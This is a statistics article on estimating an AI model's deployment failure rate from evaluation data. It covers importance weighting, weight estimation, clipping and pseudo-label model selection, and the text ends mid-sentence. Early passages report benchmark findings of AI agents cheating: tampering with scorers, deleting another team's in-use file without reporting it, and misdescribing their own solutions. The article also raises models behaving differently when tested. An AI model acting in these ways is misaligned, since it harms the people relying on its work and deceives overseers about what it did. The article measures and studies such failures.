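# Estimating Deployment Error from Evaluation Data: Importance Weighting, Pseudo-Labels and the Covariate-Shift Assumption

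## The problem: labelled tests, unlabelled use

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually runs the model on a set of test inputs, decides which responses count as failures, and reports the share that failed. The mix of inputs that users send rarely matches the mix in the test, so the failure rate in use can be well above or below the reported one. Statisticians study this problem as evaluation under distribution shift, and it arises wherever people build a predictive model in one place and use it in another. A developer can respond in three main ways: reweight the test results to match the mix of inputs in use, use a second model to supply the missing verdicts on whether the model failed on users' inputs, or run the new model on real user inputs and grade the responses.

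Some recently published rates show why a correction is needed. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared build cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's researchers write the test scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios sit in 11 environments and that the testers repeated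 each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%.

These scores are averages, and Gray Swan gives every scenario the same weight, one twenty-fifth. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. A company whose agents did only that one kind of job would meet a rate of 20%. (Nothing suggests that Astra's 0.8% actually breaks down this way; the arithmetic just shows how much room an average leaves.)

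Tests with other scenarios gave different rates for the same models. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks that make an illicit shortcut available. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable's rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and most of its cheating occurred in two environments. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the two benchmarks may also differ in what they count as cheating. Still, the two models tie on the tracker but differ by a factor of three on the honeypots, and 30% is far outside the interval of 1.2% to 7.8% that Faisal reports for Opus 5.5 on the tracker. Both sets of results could be accurate for their own scenarios, but a buyer would still not know what rate to expect, because nobody chose either set of scenarios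 to resemble the buyer's work.

### A running example

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 labelled prompts of three kinds. A prompt is labelled if someone has decided whether the model's response to it was a failure. The developer also has a sample of prompts from the setting where people will use the model. Nobody has graded any responses to these, but they are easy to sort by kind, and the last column of the table shows the result.

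| Kind of prompt | Labelled prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of evaluation | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 800 | 8 | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Agentic tasks | 150 | 9 | 6% | 15% | 40% |
| Conversations with distressed users | 50 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |

The developer measures a raw failure rate of 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%. Short questions make up four-fifths of the evaluation but half of the traffic in use. The two kinds of prompt on which the model fails more often both make up a larger share of traffic than of the evaluation. If the failure rate within each kind stays the same, 2.7% underestimates the failure rate in use.

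The table shows a second difficulty. The kind of conversation with the highest failure rate has the fewest labelled prompts. Its 10 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%, so the developer has the least precise estimate for the conversations where the model fails most often.

### Definitions and assumptions

The *input*, x, is everything the model receives before it responds, including the prompt, any instructions, files and earlier turns of the conversation. In a textbook prediction problem, the *outcome*, y, is the true answer that the model tries to predict. For a language model, y is the verdict that a person or another model, called the *grader*, gives on its response. The *loss*, L, turns the verdict into a number. Here it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but a developer could instead give a dangerous answer a loss of 50 and a clumsy one a loss of 1.

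The *evaluation distribution*, P, is the mix of inputs from which the labelled set comes. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the mix the model meets in use. Statisticians call them the source and the target; the letters follow Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*. The quantity the developer wants is the *deployment error*, the average loss over Q:

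deployment error = E_Q[L]

The evaluation estimates E_P[L], the average loss over P. To see how far apart the two can be, write m(x) for the chance that the model fails on input x, and suppose for now that this chance is the same in testing and in use. Then

E_P[L] = Σ P(x) m(x)

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(x) m(x)

E_Q[L] − E_P[L] = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] m(x)

The gap is zero if the two mixes are identical or if the model fails equally often on every kind of input. It is large when the two factors in the sum are linked, so that the inputs that are more common in use than in the test are also the ones the model handles badly, as in the running example.

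The supposition about m(x) needs defending, and the usual defence is to assume *covariate shift*. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Under covariate shift the inputs differ between the two settings, but the chance of each outcome given the input does not:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x

In the example, this means that a given agentic prompt is as likely to end in failure when a customer sends it as when a tester does. The assumption is about the full prompt, and the three kinds only roughly summarize it. The 6% applies in deployment only if the agentic prompts there are also about as hard, on average, as those in the evaluation. If customers bring longer tasks than the testers wrote, the developer needs finer categories, even though covariate shift still holds for each prompt.

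The other condition is *overlap*. Every kind of input found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the evaluation:

if Q(x) > 0, then P(x) > 0

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use a stricter version, which puts a ceiling on how much more common any input can be in use than in the evaluation:

Q(x) / P(x) ≤ C for some finite number C

At the level of the three kinds, the example meets the condition with C = 3, because none of them is more than three times as common in use as in the evaluation. But suppose 5% of use consisted of prompts in a language that the evaluation left out. The 1,000 results would contain no direct evidence about those prompts, so any estimate for them would need an extra assumption, such as that the model does as well in that language as in English.

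Given covariate shift and overlap, the evaluator can in principle work out the deployment error without any outcomes from deployment, for example by counting each labelled result more or less heavily according to how common its input is in use. Ulichney and Coston prove a result of this kind for any fixed model and loss function. They also point out that an evaluator cannot directly test the covariate-shift assumption with the observable data. That would require comparing outcomes for the same inputs in both settings, and the deployment outcomes are missing.

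The evaluator has two datasets. The first contains labelled draws from P, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its outcome. The second contains unlabelled draws from Q, each an input x without its outcome.

Real use does produce some labelled failures, because people complain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier sorted them by type and severity, and rated 3.4% as severe. This figure doesn't measure how often agent runs end badly, because nobody counted the runs that went well. People are presumably also quicker to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. Such reports can alert a developer to a kind of failure that the evaluation left out, but they can't be treated as a random sample from Q.

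### What is different about a language model

Much of the theory developed around prediction problems like those in medicine. Ulichney and Coston use the example of clinical decision-making instruments, which are models that help with diagnosis, triage and treatment. Researchers often develop these models on one population of patients, and hospitals then use them on another. A new hospital can run such a model on its own patients and see every prediction, but it lacks the true answers to compare them with. Doctors may learn whether a patient has the disease only after a further test, which they order for some patients and not others.

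With a language model, the missing label is often a judgement of the response rather than a later outcome, and the developer can pay for that judgement. The developer can run the new model on a prompt from use and have a person or a second model grade the response. A second model's grade is itself a kind of pseudo-label (a label that a model has predicted). Whether data from use is labelled therefore depends largely on how much the developer will spend on grading. But some failures do depend on later events. For example, a software patch may look fine to any grader today and break something next month.

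OpenAI already works this way on part of its traffic. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had the new GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies for past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then used automatic labelling to find the replies that broke its content rules. OpenAI warns that these labels may lack precision, especially for rare behaviours.

Even a careful human reader can find it hard to judge whether a run failed. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the benchmark's grader had marked as cheating, the flags at first looked like bugs in the grader, and a reader who stopped there would have dismissed real failures. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code.

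In the hospital example, the covariate-shift assumption is that two patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of disease, whichever hospital they attend. For a language model, the assumption is that the model responds to a given prompt in the same way in testing and in use, and that the grader holds both sets of responses to the same standard. The model's responses could differ if it can detect that it is being tested.

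### Three questions that need different evidence

People who ask how a model will do in deployment may want to know how high its error will be, which of several models will do best, or whether a new model will do worse than the one it replaces. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering another.

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, or estimating how many users a failure will reach, needs to know how high the error is. This is the most demanding of the questions, because every distortion in the estimate stays in the answer. For this reason, OpenAI separates two kinds of figure. The first is error rates on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models handled poorly. The company says these rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The second is a forecast of rates in use,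 based on the rerun conversations, which puts violations of the harassment policy at about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns. At rates that low, the grader's errors matter a great deal. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in every thousand would add about 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns, more than ten times the rate being measured.

To choose between two models, a developer only needs to know which has the lower deployment error. A grader that is too harsh on both by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but the mix of inputs still can. Wang gives a small simulation constructed so that covariate shift holds. The task is to fit a curve to noisy points, and the three candidate models differ only in how strongly a penalty smooths the fit. Five-sixths of the labelled points lie in the left half of the range, while five-sixths of the deployment inputs lie in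 the right half. The simulation measures excess risk, which is how much worse a model does than the best possible predictor.

| Inputs | Small penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation distribution (P) | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Deployment distribution (Q) | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.100 |

A developer who relied on the results on P would pick the medium penalty and get a model about 40% worse on Q than the one with the small penalty. In the right half, where labelled points are scarce, the medium penalty smooths away too much of the curve.

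To check whether a new model is worse than the last one, a developer can run both on the prompts people sent to the last one. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, comparing simulated rates of disallowed content for both so that quirks of the simulation would affect both. It expects GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. Two categories showed a statistically significant change. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test was lenient, with a significance threshold of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories, so chance could account for one of these changes.

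A rise from 0.05% to 0.07% is a 40% increase, or two more violations in every 10,000 turns. OpenAI judged the level low enough to release the model. Conversely, a new model may be no worse than its predecessor and still fail too often, if the predecessor did. Difficult test sets can also distort the comparison between old and new models. If the developer collects inputs on which the old model failed, the test favours the new model and is unlikely to reveal any new kinds of failure.

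## The case for importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects an evaluation by counting some labelled results more heavily than others. Each result's weight is how common its kind of prompt is in deployment divided by how common it is in the test, so a result counts double if its kind of prompt is twice as common in deployment. Pollsters make the same correction when their sample contains too few young people. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied importance weighting to covariate shift to fit models that would predict well on the deployment distribution. The same weights can also be used to estimate the deployment error of an existing model.

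The *importance weight* of an input is the ratio of its two frequencies:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

### From the evaluation average to the deployment average

Write m_P(x) for the chance that the model fails on input x in the evaluation, and m_Q(x) for the chance that it fails on x in use. Then

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(x) m_Q(x)  (definition of deployment error)

= Σ Q(x) m_P(x)  (covariate shift: the two chances are equal)

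= Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x)] m_P(x)  (overlap: P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is)

= E_P[w L]  (definition of the weight)

The average loss in use therefore equals the average of weight times loss over the evaluation distribution P. The labelled set is a sample from P, so the developer can use it to estimate this weighted average.

The derivation also shows what happens when an assumption doesn't hold. If, on every input, the model fails one percentage point more often in use than in testing, the weighted estimate is one point too low, however many labelled results there are. If some inputs in use never appear in the evaluation, they drop out of the sum, as though the model never failed on them.

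The model and the loss can be of any kind, as in Ulichney and Coston's result. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the identity for any function of input and outcome that has a finite average. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) follows the same steps for calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

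### The running example, corrected

In the running example, the developer can read the weights off the two columns of shares.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use ÷ share of evaluation | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 50% ÷ 80% | 0.625 | 8 | 5 |
| Agentic tasks | 40% ÷ 15% | 2.67 | 9 | 24 |
| Conversations with distressed users | 10% ÷ 5% | 2.0 | 10 | 20 |
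| All | | | 27 | 49 |

The corrected failure rate is 4.9%, compared with a raw rate of 2.7%. Nine failures on agentic tasks account for almost half of the corrected rate, so one wrong verdict on such a task changes the estimate by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

The corrected rate is less precise than the raw rate, with a standard error of about 1 point compared with about 0.5. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 2.9% to 6.9%. The raw interval, 1.7% to 3.7%, is narrower, but it is for the failure rate on the evaluation mix, and it excludes the corrected rate of 4.9%.

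The usual summary of this loss is the weight-based sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,579 ≈ 633

By this measure, the 1,000 weighted results are about as informative as 633 equally weighted ones. Elvira (2018) traces the idea to a comparison of the variances of the weighted estimator and a plain average. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for which prompts failed. In this example, the failures are mostly on heavily weighted prompts, which makes the estimate less precise than the formula implies. A plain random sample of about 460 graded prompts from use would give the same standard error of 1 point.

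The best argument for importance weighting is that, with correct weights, the estimate is unbiased for any model the developer tests, and it comes with an error bar. The developer doesn't need a theory of when the model fails, or a second model to predict its failures. The same weights work for every candidate model and every loss, and the developer can fix them before seeing any results, which leaves less room to adjust them until the answer looks good. The developer also has to fix the model in advance. If they tune it on the labelled set and then weight the results from that same set, the estimate will usually understate the model's error.

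Importance weighting depends heavily on having correct weights. In simulation, where the technique originated, the analyst chooses P and so knows the weights exactly. A tester can sometimes do the same, for instance by oversampling dangerous prompts at a known rate. More often, the evaluation set already exists, and the developer has to accept whatever weights follow from it. In his lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018), Owen notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

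### Two estimators and their variance

There are two common ways to turn the identity into an estimate from n labelled results:

plain estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) L_i

self-normalised estimate = Σ w(x_i) L_i / Σ w(x_i)

The plain and self-normalised estimates agree in the running example because the weights there add up to 1,000. Weights average 1 over the whole of P, but generally not over a particular sample. The plain estimate is exactly unbiased, but it can take impossible values. If a set of 20 results includes one failure with a weight of 50, the plain estimate of the failure rate is 250%. The self-normalised estimate is always between 0 and 100%. It has a small bias, but Elvira notes that this vanishes quickly as the sample grows.

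Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how reliable weighting is when the weights are known. Write R for the deployment error. The variance of the plain estimate is

(E_P[w²L²] − R²) / n

For losses between 0 and 1, they show that the first term can't exceed E_P[w²], the mean squared weight (or second moment of the weights). This bound requires no knowledge of the model's failures. In the running example the mean squared weight is 1.58, so the standard error is at most 4 points. The actual figure is about 1 point, because the bound also covers a model that fails on everything. A sharper version of their bound uses the failure rate R as well, and limits the term to the largest weight times R. Here that product is 2.67 × 0.049, or 0.131, compared with a true value of 0.107, and the standard error is then at most 1.1 points.

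Cortes and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ weighted estimate + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

For the running example, with δ = 0.05 and the weights treated as known, this formula gives an upper bound of about 15% on the deployment error. A developer could not use it with these data to show that the error is under 10%, even though the ordinary interval ends at 6.9%.

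Could a cleverer analysis get rid of the dependence on the mean squared weight? Cortes and colleagues show that it can't in general, using a model that fails on every input. The plain estimate for such a model is just the average of the sampled weights, which misses the true value of 1 by an amount that depends on how widely the weights vary. (The self-normalised estimate would be exactly 1 in this case, so the example is a good advertisement for normalising.)

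Importance weighting can work even when the weights have no ceiling. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give a simple case in which evaluation inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 while deployment inputs have density −log(x). The weight of an input grows without limit as x approaches 0, but the mean squared weight is only 2, so weighting would cut the labelled set's effective size by about half. Cortes and colleagues prove guarantees for such cases, provided the mean squared weight is finite. Halving the guaranteed error then takes about 6.3 times as many labelled results, compared with four times when the weights have a ceiling.

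These guarantees no longer hold if the mean squared weight is infinite. When both input distributions are bell curves, this happens if the standard deviation of the evaluation inputs is less than about 0.71 times that of the deployment inputs. Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted data at two ratios of these standard deviations. It learned quickly at 0.75, but at 0.3 its error stayed close to 50%, or chance, even with 5,000 training points. Overlap held in both cases, since a bell curve never reaches zero. But the narrower evaluation distribution produced very few points far from the centre, and those few carried nearly all the weight.

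### Why many small differences add up

A more common problem is that inputs have many features, each of which differs a little between evaluation and deployment. Suppose a developer describes each prompt by 100 independent numbers. Each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both settings, but its mean is 0 in evaluation and 0.3 in deployment. For any one number, the two curves overlap by 88%, so someone comparing them one number at a time would probably conclude that the evaluation was quite representative.

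For a single number, the weight is

w(x) = exp(0.3x − 0.045)

and its mean square over P is e^(0.3²) = e^0.09, or about 1.09. Because the numbers are independent, the weight of the whole prompt is the product of the 100 separate weights, and the mean squares multiply as well:

E_P[w²] = (e^0.09)^100 = e^9 ≈ 8,100

Dividing the number of labelled results by the mean squared weight gives the weight-based sample size that theory predicts.

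| Numbers describing each prompt | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 labelled results are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 9,139 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 4,066 |
| 50 | 90 | 111 |
| 100 | 8,103 | about 1 |

The error still shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For a similar Gaussian example, the lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods* say that the rate is independent of dimension "but the constant explodes".

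The developer may not notice, because the weight-based sample size computed from the 10,000 weights in hand would usually be a few dozen rather than one. Most of the mean square comes from enormous weights on inputs so rare in the evaluation that 10,000 draws almost never include one. A low value is therefore a reliable warning, but a high value is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

This example may overstate the difficulty, because many of the 100 numbers may have nothing to do with whether the model fails. Weighting on those numbers adds variance without removing any bias. If the weights are too variable to be useful, the developer can replace the numbers with a coarser description, such as a few classes of prompt. But the developer then has to assume that the prompts within each class are about as hard in use as in the test, which may be false.

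### Where the weights come from

With three kinds of prompt, the developer can estimate the weights by counting. The counts are uncertain too, but with a sample of 1,000 prompts from use, this uncertainty raises the standard error of the corrected rate by less than 0.02 points. Counting stops working when the prompts are described in so much detail that no two are alike.

One approach is to estimate P(x) and Q(x) separately and divide. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, describe versions that fit a bell curve to each set of inputs, or that place a small bump at each data point and add the bumps up. They warn that fitting distributions such as the bell curve tends to produce highly variable weights. Also, where P(x) is small, a slight error in estimating it changes the ratio a great deal.

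Most later methods estimate the ratio directly. The easiest to explain uses a classifier. The developer pools the inputs from both settings and trains a model to predict which setting an input came from. If c(x) is the predicted probability that x came from deployment, and the pool contains n_P evaluation inputs and n_Q deployment inputs, then

w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

In the running example, a pool of 1,000 prompts from each setting contains 150 agentic prompts from the evaluation and 400 from use. A good classifier therefore gives an agentic prompt a probability of 400/550, or 0.727, of coming from use. The formula converts this probability to a weight of 2.67, as before.

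The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, but high accuracy at sorting the inputs is a bad sign, because it means the two settings have little in common. In the 100-number example, the best possible classifier would be right 93% of the time. When a probability is close to 1, a small error in it causes a large error in the weight. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99. Wang, Long and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds M, the mean squared error of the weights is at most (M + 1)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities, which is 14,641 times for M = 10. That is a worst case, but it explains why they put so much effort into keeping the weights small.

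Kouw and Loog describe three other direct methods, which differ in how they measure the mismatch between the reweighted evaluation inputs and the deployment inputs:

- Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the two sets agree on the averages of a very rich collection of features. It solves for one weight per labelled example, so it becomes slow on large datasets, and in its basic form it has to start again when new examples arrive.
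- KLIEP (the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure) models the weight as a sum of simple functions. It makes the average log weight over the deployment inputs as large as possible, while keeping the average weight over the evaluation inputs at 1. The result is a formula that also applies to new inputs.
- Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared gap between the estimated weight ŵ and the true one. The true weight is unknown, but on expanding the square, the only parts that depend on ŵ are ½E_P[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ], and both of these are averages that the developer can compute from unlabelled inputs.

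Liu, Fan and colleagues study ratios with no upper bound, which many earlier analyses ruled out by assumption. They first estimate the ratio of the deployment distribution to a mixture of that distribution and P, instead of to P itself. If deployment makes up half of the mixture, this relative ratio can never exceed 2, which makes it much easier to estimate. They then cut off estimates that come too close to the upper limit and convert the result back into an ordinary weight. The cut-off matters because the conversion is very sensitive near the limit, where a relative ratio of 1.96 corresponds to a weight of 49 and one of 1.98 to a weight of 99. They prove near-optimal error rates for fitting a curve with the resulting weights. The proof requires a somewhat stronger condition than a finite mean squared weight, and a supply of unlabelled inputs that grows as a power of the number of labelled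 ones. A company with millions of logged prompts should have enough unlabelled inputs.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that for losses between 0 and 1, errors in the weights bias the final estimate by at most the average absolute error of the weights over P. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, the estimated failure rate could be off by as much as 10 percentage points, which is twice the rate in the running example. The bias would only be that large if the errors all had the same sign and fell on inputs where the model fails. The usual error bar treats the weights as known, so it leaves out this bias when they are estimated.

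### Clipping and flattening

When a few results dominate the estimate, people often clip the weights by choosing a ceiling and replacing any larger weight with it. This lowers the variance but adds bias. For the plain estimate of a failure rate, the bias can only be downward, because clipping never increases a failure's contribution. If the developer in the running example clips at 2, the plain estimate falls from 4.9% to 4.3%. The self-normalised estimate falls only to 4.8%, because its denominator shrinks too.

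Cortes and colleagues tried clipping on their two-dimensional classification task. It made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the settings than when they come from estimation errors. Smoothing worked better. They sorted the weights into groups of similar size and gave every example its group's average, and the classifier learned faster than with the original weights. One artificial task is thin evidence for a general rule, but the distinction between correct and mistaken large weights seems right to me regardless of the task, because a correct large weight marks an input that the evaluation badly under-represents.

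Flattening is a gentler alternative, in which the developer raises each weight w to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 makes every weight 1, which removes the correction, while λ = 1 applies it in full. In the running example, the self-normalised estimate varies with λ as follows.

| Exponent λ | Estimated failure rate | Weight-based sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 899 |
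| 1 | 4.9% | 633 |

The 3.7% in the middle row is the failure rate for a mix of prompts partway between the test and real use, and no user population has that mix. Flattening makes more sense for its original purpose, fitting a model, where a slightly wrong target can be worth accepting if the fitted model becomes much more stable.

The best exponent depends on how different the settings are and how much labelled data there is. Shimodaira proposed choosing it with a formula that balances fit against complexity. Zhang, Xie and Zhang argue against choosing a single exponent. They fit one model for each of a range of exponents and average the models, using the data to choose each model's share. When none of the models can match the true curve exactly, their average does as well, in large samples, as the best average of the same models. When the models can match it, the average moves towards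 the unweighted fit, which is desirable because there is then no error for weighting to correct and it only adds noise.

### Using weights to choose between models

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used the weights to choose the exponent, and their method can also choose between models of any sort. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Their version multiplies the error on each left-out example by that example's importance weight.

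To prove this, suppose the procedure leaves out one example at a time. The model trained on the other n − 1 examples doesn't depend on the one left out, so it counts as a fixed model and the weighting identity applies to it. The average over all n examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment error of a model trained on n − 1 examples, which is nearly the same as one trained on n. As before, the argument works for any loss and any kind of model.

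In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the deployment inputs on 2, so the line had to perform well where training points were scarce. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the exponent by weighted cross-validation gave an average error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best choice in each repetition would have achieved. Ordinary cross-validation gave 0.356. The gap was smaller in a classification task, where the error rate was 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation, against a best possible 9.0%. Replacing the known weights with estimated ones made the results only slightly worse, but the inputs had one or two dimensions.

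Sugiyama and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of brain activity, from which a classifier had to identify the movement a person was preparing. The 14 datasets came from five people, and the signals had drifted between the training and test sessions. Weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets and worse on none. The margins on those three were 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, which is fewer than two recordings in a test set of 112, so this is weak support. They also caution that an unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a good choice of model, because the estimate still has variance.

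### Guarantees that use weights

Some developers want a guarantee about the error rate as well as an estimate of it. In *conformal risk control*, a developer uses labelled data to set a threshold, such as how confident a system must be before it answers, so that the expected loss stays below a chosen level. Aldirawi and colleagues extend this to covariate shift by weighting the losses. Under their guarantee, the expected loss can exceed the chosen level by a margin proportional to the largest weight. With 10,000 labelled examples and 100 candidate thresholds, the main part of the margin is about 1.8 points if all the weights are 1. If the largest weight is 10, it is about 18 points, and reducing it to 1.8 would take a hundred times as many labelled examples.

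The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the weights. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the weights are estimated instead. They consider a question-answering system that must answer at least a set share of deployment questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. Their procedure either certifies that the system meets both conditions or refuses. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the version with known weights issued certificates in 583 and the version with estimated weights in 8, and neither issued a false one. A simpler plug-in method, which had no guarantee covering both conditions, produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

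They also prove that some assumption about the structure of the weights is necessary. If a developer knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can match the known-weight guarantee, however large the sample. Their working version assumes that the inputs fall into a fixed set of cells and that only the shares of the cells change, as with the three kinds of prompt in the running example. When they applied it to real data, with labelled questions about Wikipedia articles and deployment questions about news stories, it did not certify the system.

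In one family of their simulated problems, the weight-based sample size had almost no relation to the number of labelled examples that certification required, with a rank correlation of 0.03. A similar measure that counted only the questions the system chose to answer had a correlation of 0.94. To judge whether a weighted estimate is trustworthy, a developer should therefore look at the weights on the inputs that determine the result, which for a failure rate are mostly the failures.

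## The case for choosing models with pseudo-labels

A developer can use pseudo-labels to estimate the missing deployment outcomes, rather than estimating how common each input is in the two settings, as importance weighting requires. The developer trains a model on the labelled evaluation data, uses it to predict outcomes for the deployment inputs, and treats those predictions as labels. The predictions may be worst where labelled data are scarce, which is where the developer most needs them. Wang proved that a developer can still select a nearly optimal model using fairly inaccurate pseudo-labels, as long as their errors are mostly random rather than systematic. The proof covers one type of model, kernel ridge regression.

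### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a curve f to n labelled points (x_i, y_i), where each y is a number. It chooses the curve that minimises

(1/n) Σ [f(x_i) − y_i]² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared distance between the curve and the points. The second is a penalty on complicated curves, and λ sets its strength. The measure of complexity, ‖f‖, depends on the *kernel*, a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. In Wang's simulations the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the kernel is the smaller of the two numbers, and

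‖f‖² = ∫ f′(x)² dx

This is the total squared slope of the curve. A curve that zigzags through every noisy point has steep slopes, so its penalty is large.

The best curve always has the form f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x), with one term for each of the n labelled points, so a computer only has to find n coefficients. The standard calculation uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of points, which for 100,000 points has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. Della Vecchia, Mavakala Watusadisi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, name time and especially memory as the obstacles to using kernel methods on large datasets.

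If λ is small, the curve follows the noise and would change noticeably with a fresh sample, which is called *variance*. If λ is large, the curve is too flat, and this systematic error, called *bias*, would remain even after averaging the fits from many samples. A good λ balances the two, and the right balance depends on the deployment distribution Q.

Wang illustrates this with n labelled inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the deployment inputs have the same spread, the best penalty λ shrinks as n^(−2/3). If every deployment input is the same single point, it shrinks as 1/n. With 1,000 labelled points, and ignoring constants, these penalties are 0.01 and 0.001. Wang also proves that no single λ suits both cases, because for some curves any fixed choice makes the error in one case larger than the achievable error by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^(1/15). This bound grows slowly,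 reaching about 2.5 at a million points before constants, so the theorem is better evidence that adapting to Q helps than that it helps a lot.

Developers usually choose λ by *hold-out validation*, which means setting aside some labelled data, measuring each candidate's error on it, and keeping the candidate with the lowest error. Under covariate shift, this selects the candidate that does best on the evaluation distribution P. In the three-penalty simulation described earlier, hold-out validation would select the medium penalty, although the small one does better on Q.

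### Split, impute and select

Wang's method has four steps.

1. Split the labelled data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidate models on the first half, one for each penalty in a list that starts near 1/n and doubles until it reaches about 1.
3. Train the imputation model on the second half with a single small penalty, about 1/n, and use it to predict an outcome for each of the N unlabelled deployment inputs.
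4. Select the candidate whose predictions on the deployment inputs are closest to these pseudo-labels.

Writing ỹ_i for the pseudo-label of deployment input x_i, the score in the last step is

score(f) = (1/N) Σ [f(x_i) − ỹ_i]²

The score is for ranking candidates and doesn't estimate their error, because the mistakes of the imputation model are mixed into it.

The imputation model and the candidates must be fitted to separate parts of the data, because the imputation model usually has the same penalty as the least smooth candidate. If those two were fitted to the same data, they would be the same curve, so that candidate would have zero error against the pseudo-labels and the method would always select it.

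Wang first tried the method on an extension of the three-penalty simulation. The true curve was a cosine, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Wang trained 14 candidates, with penalties from 0.0002 to 1.6384, on 250 labelled points. Only about 42 of those points would fall in the right half of the range, where five-sixths of the deployment inputs lay. The imputation model used the smallest of the 14 penalties and trained on another 250 labelled points. There were 500 unlabelled deployment inputs.

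In the right half, the candidate selected using pseudo-labels fitted about as well as the one selected by an *oracle*, which uses the true values of the curve. Ordinary hold-out selected a curve that was too smooth there. The imputation model's curve was too jagged to predict well, but it was useful for judging the others. This is only an illustration, because it used a single draw of the data.

The larger simulation had 100 runs at each of five sample sizes, from 2,000 to 32,000 labelled points, with as many unlabelled inputs as labelled ones. Wang made the shift more severe as the sample grew. Inputs in the right half were about 13 times as common in deployment as in the evaluation data at the smallest sample size, and 32 times as common at the largest. The number of labelled points there therefore rose only from about 150 to 980, while the total rose sixteenfold.

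For each method Wang estimated an exponent α such that the excess risk falls roughly as n^(−α).

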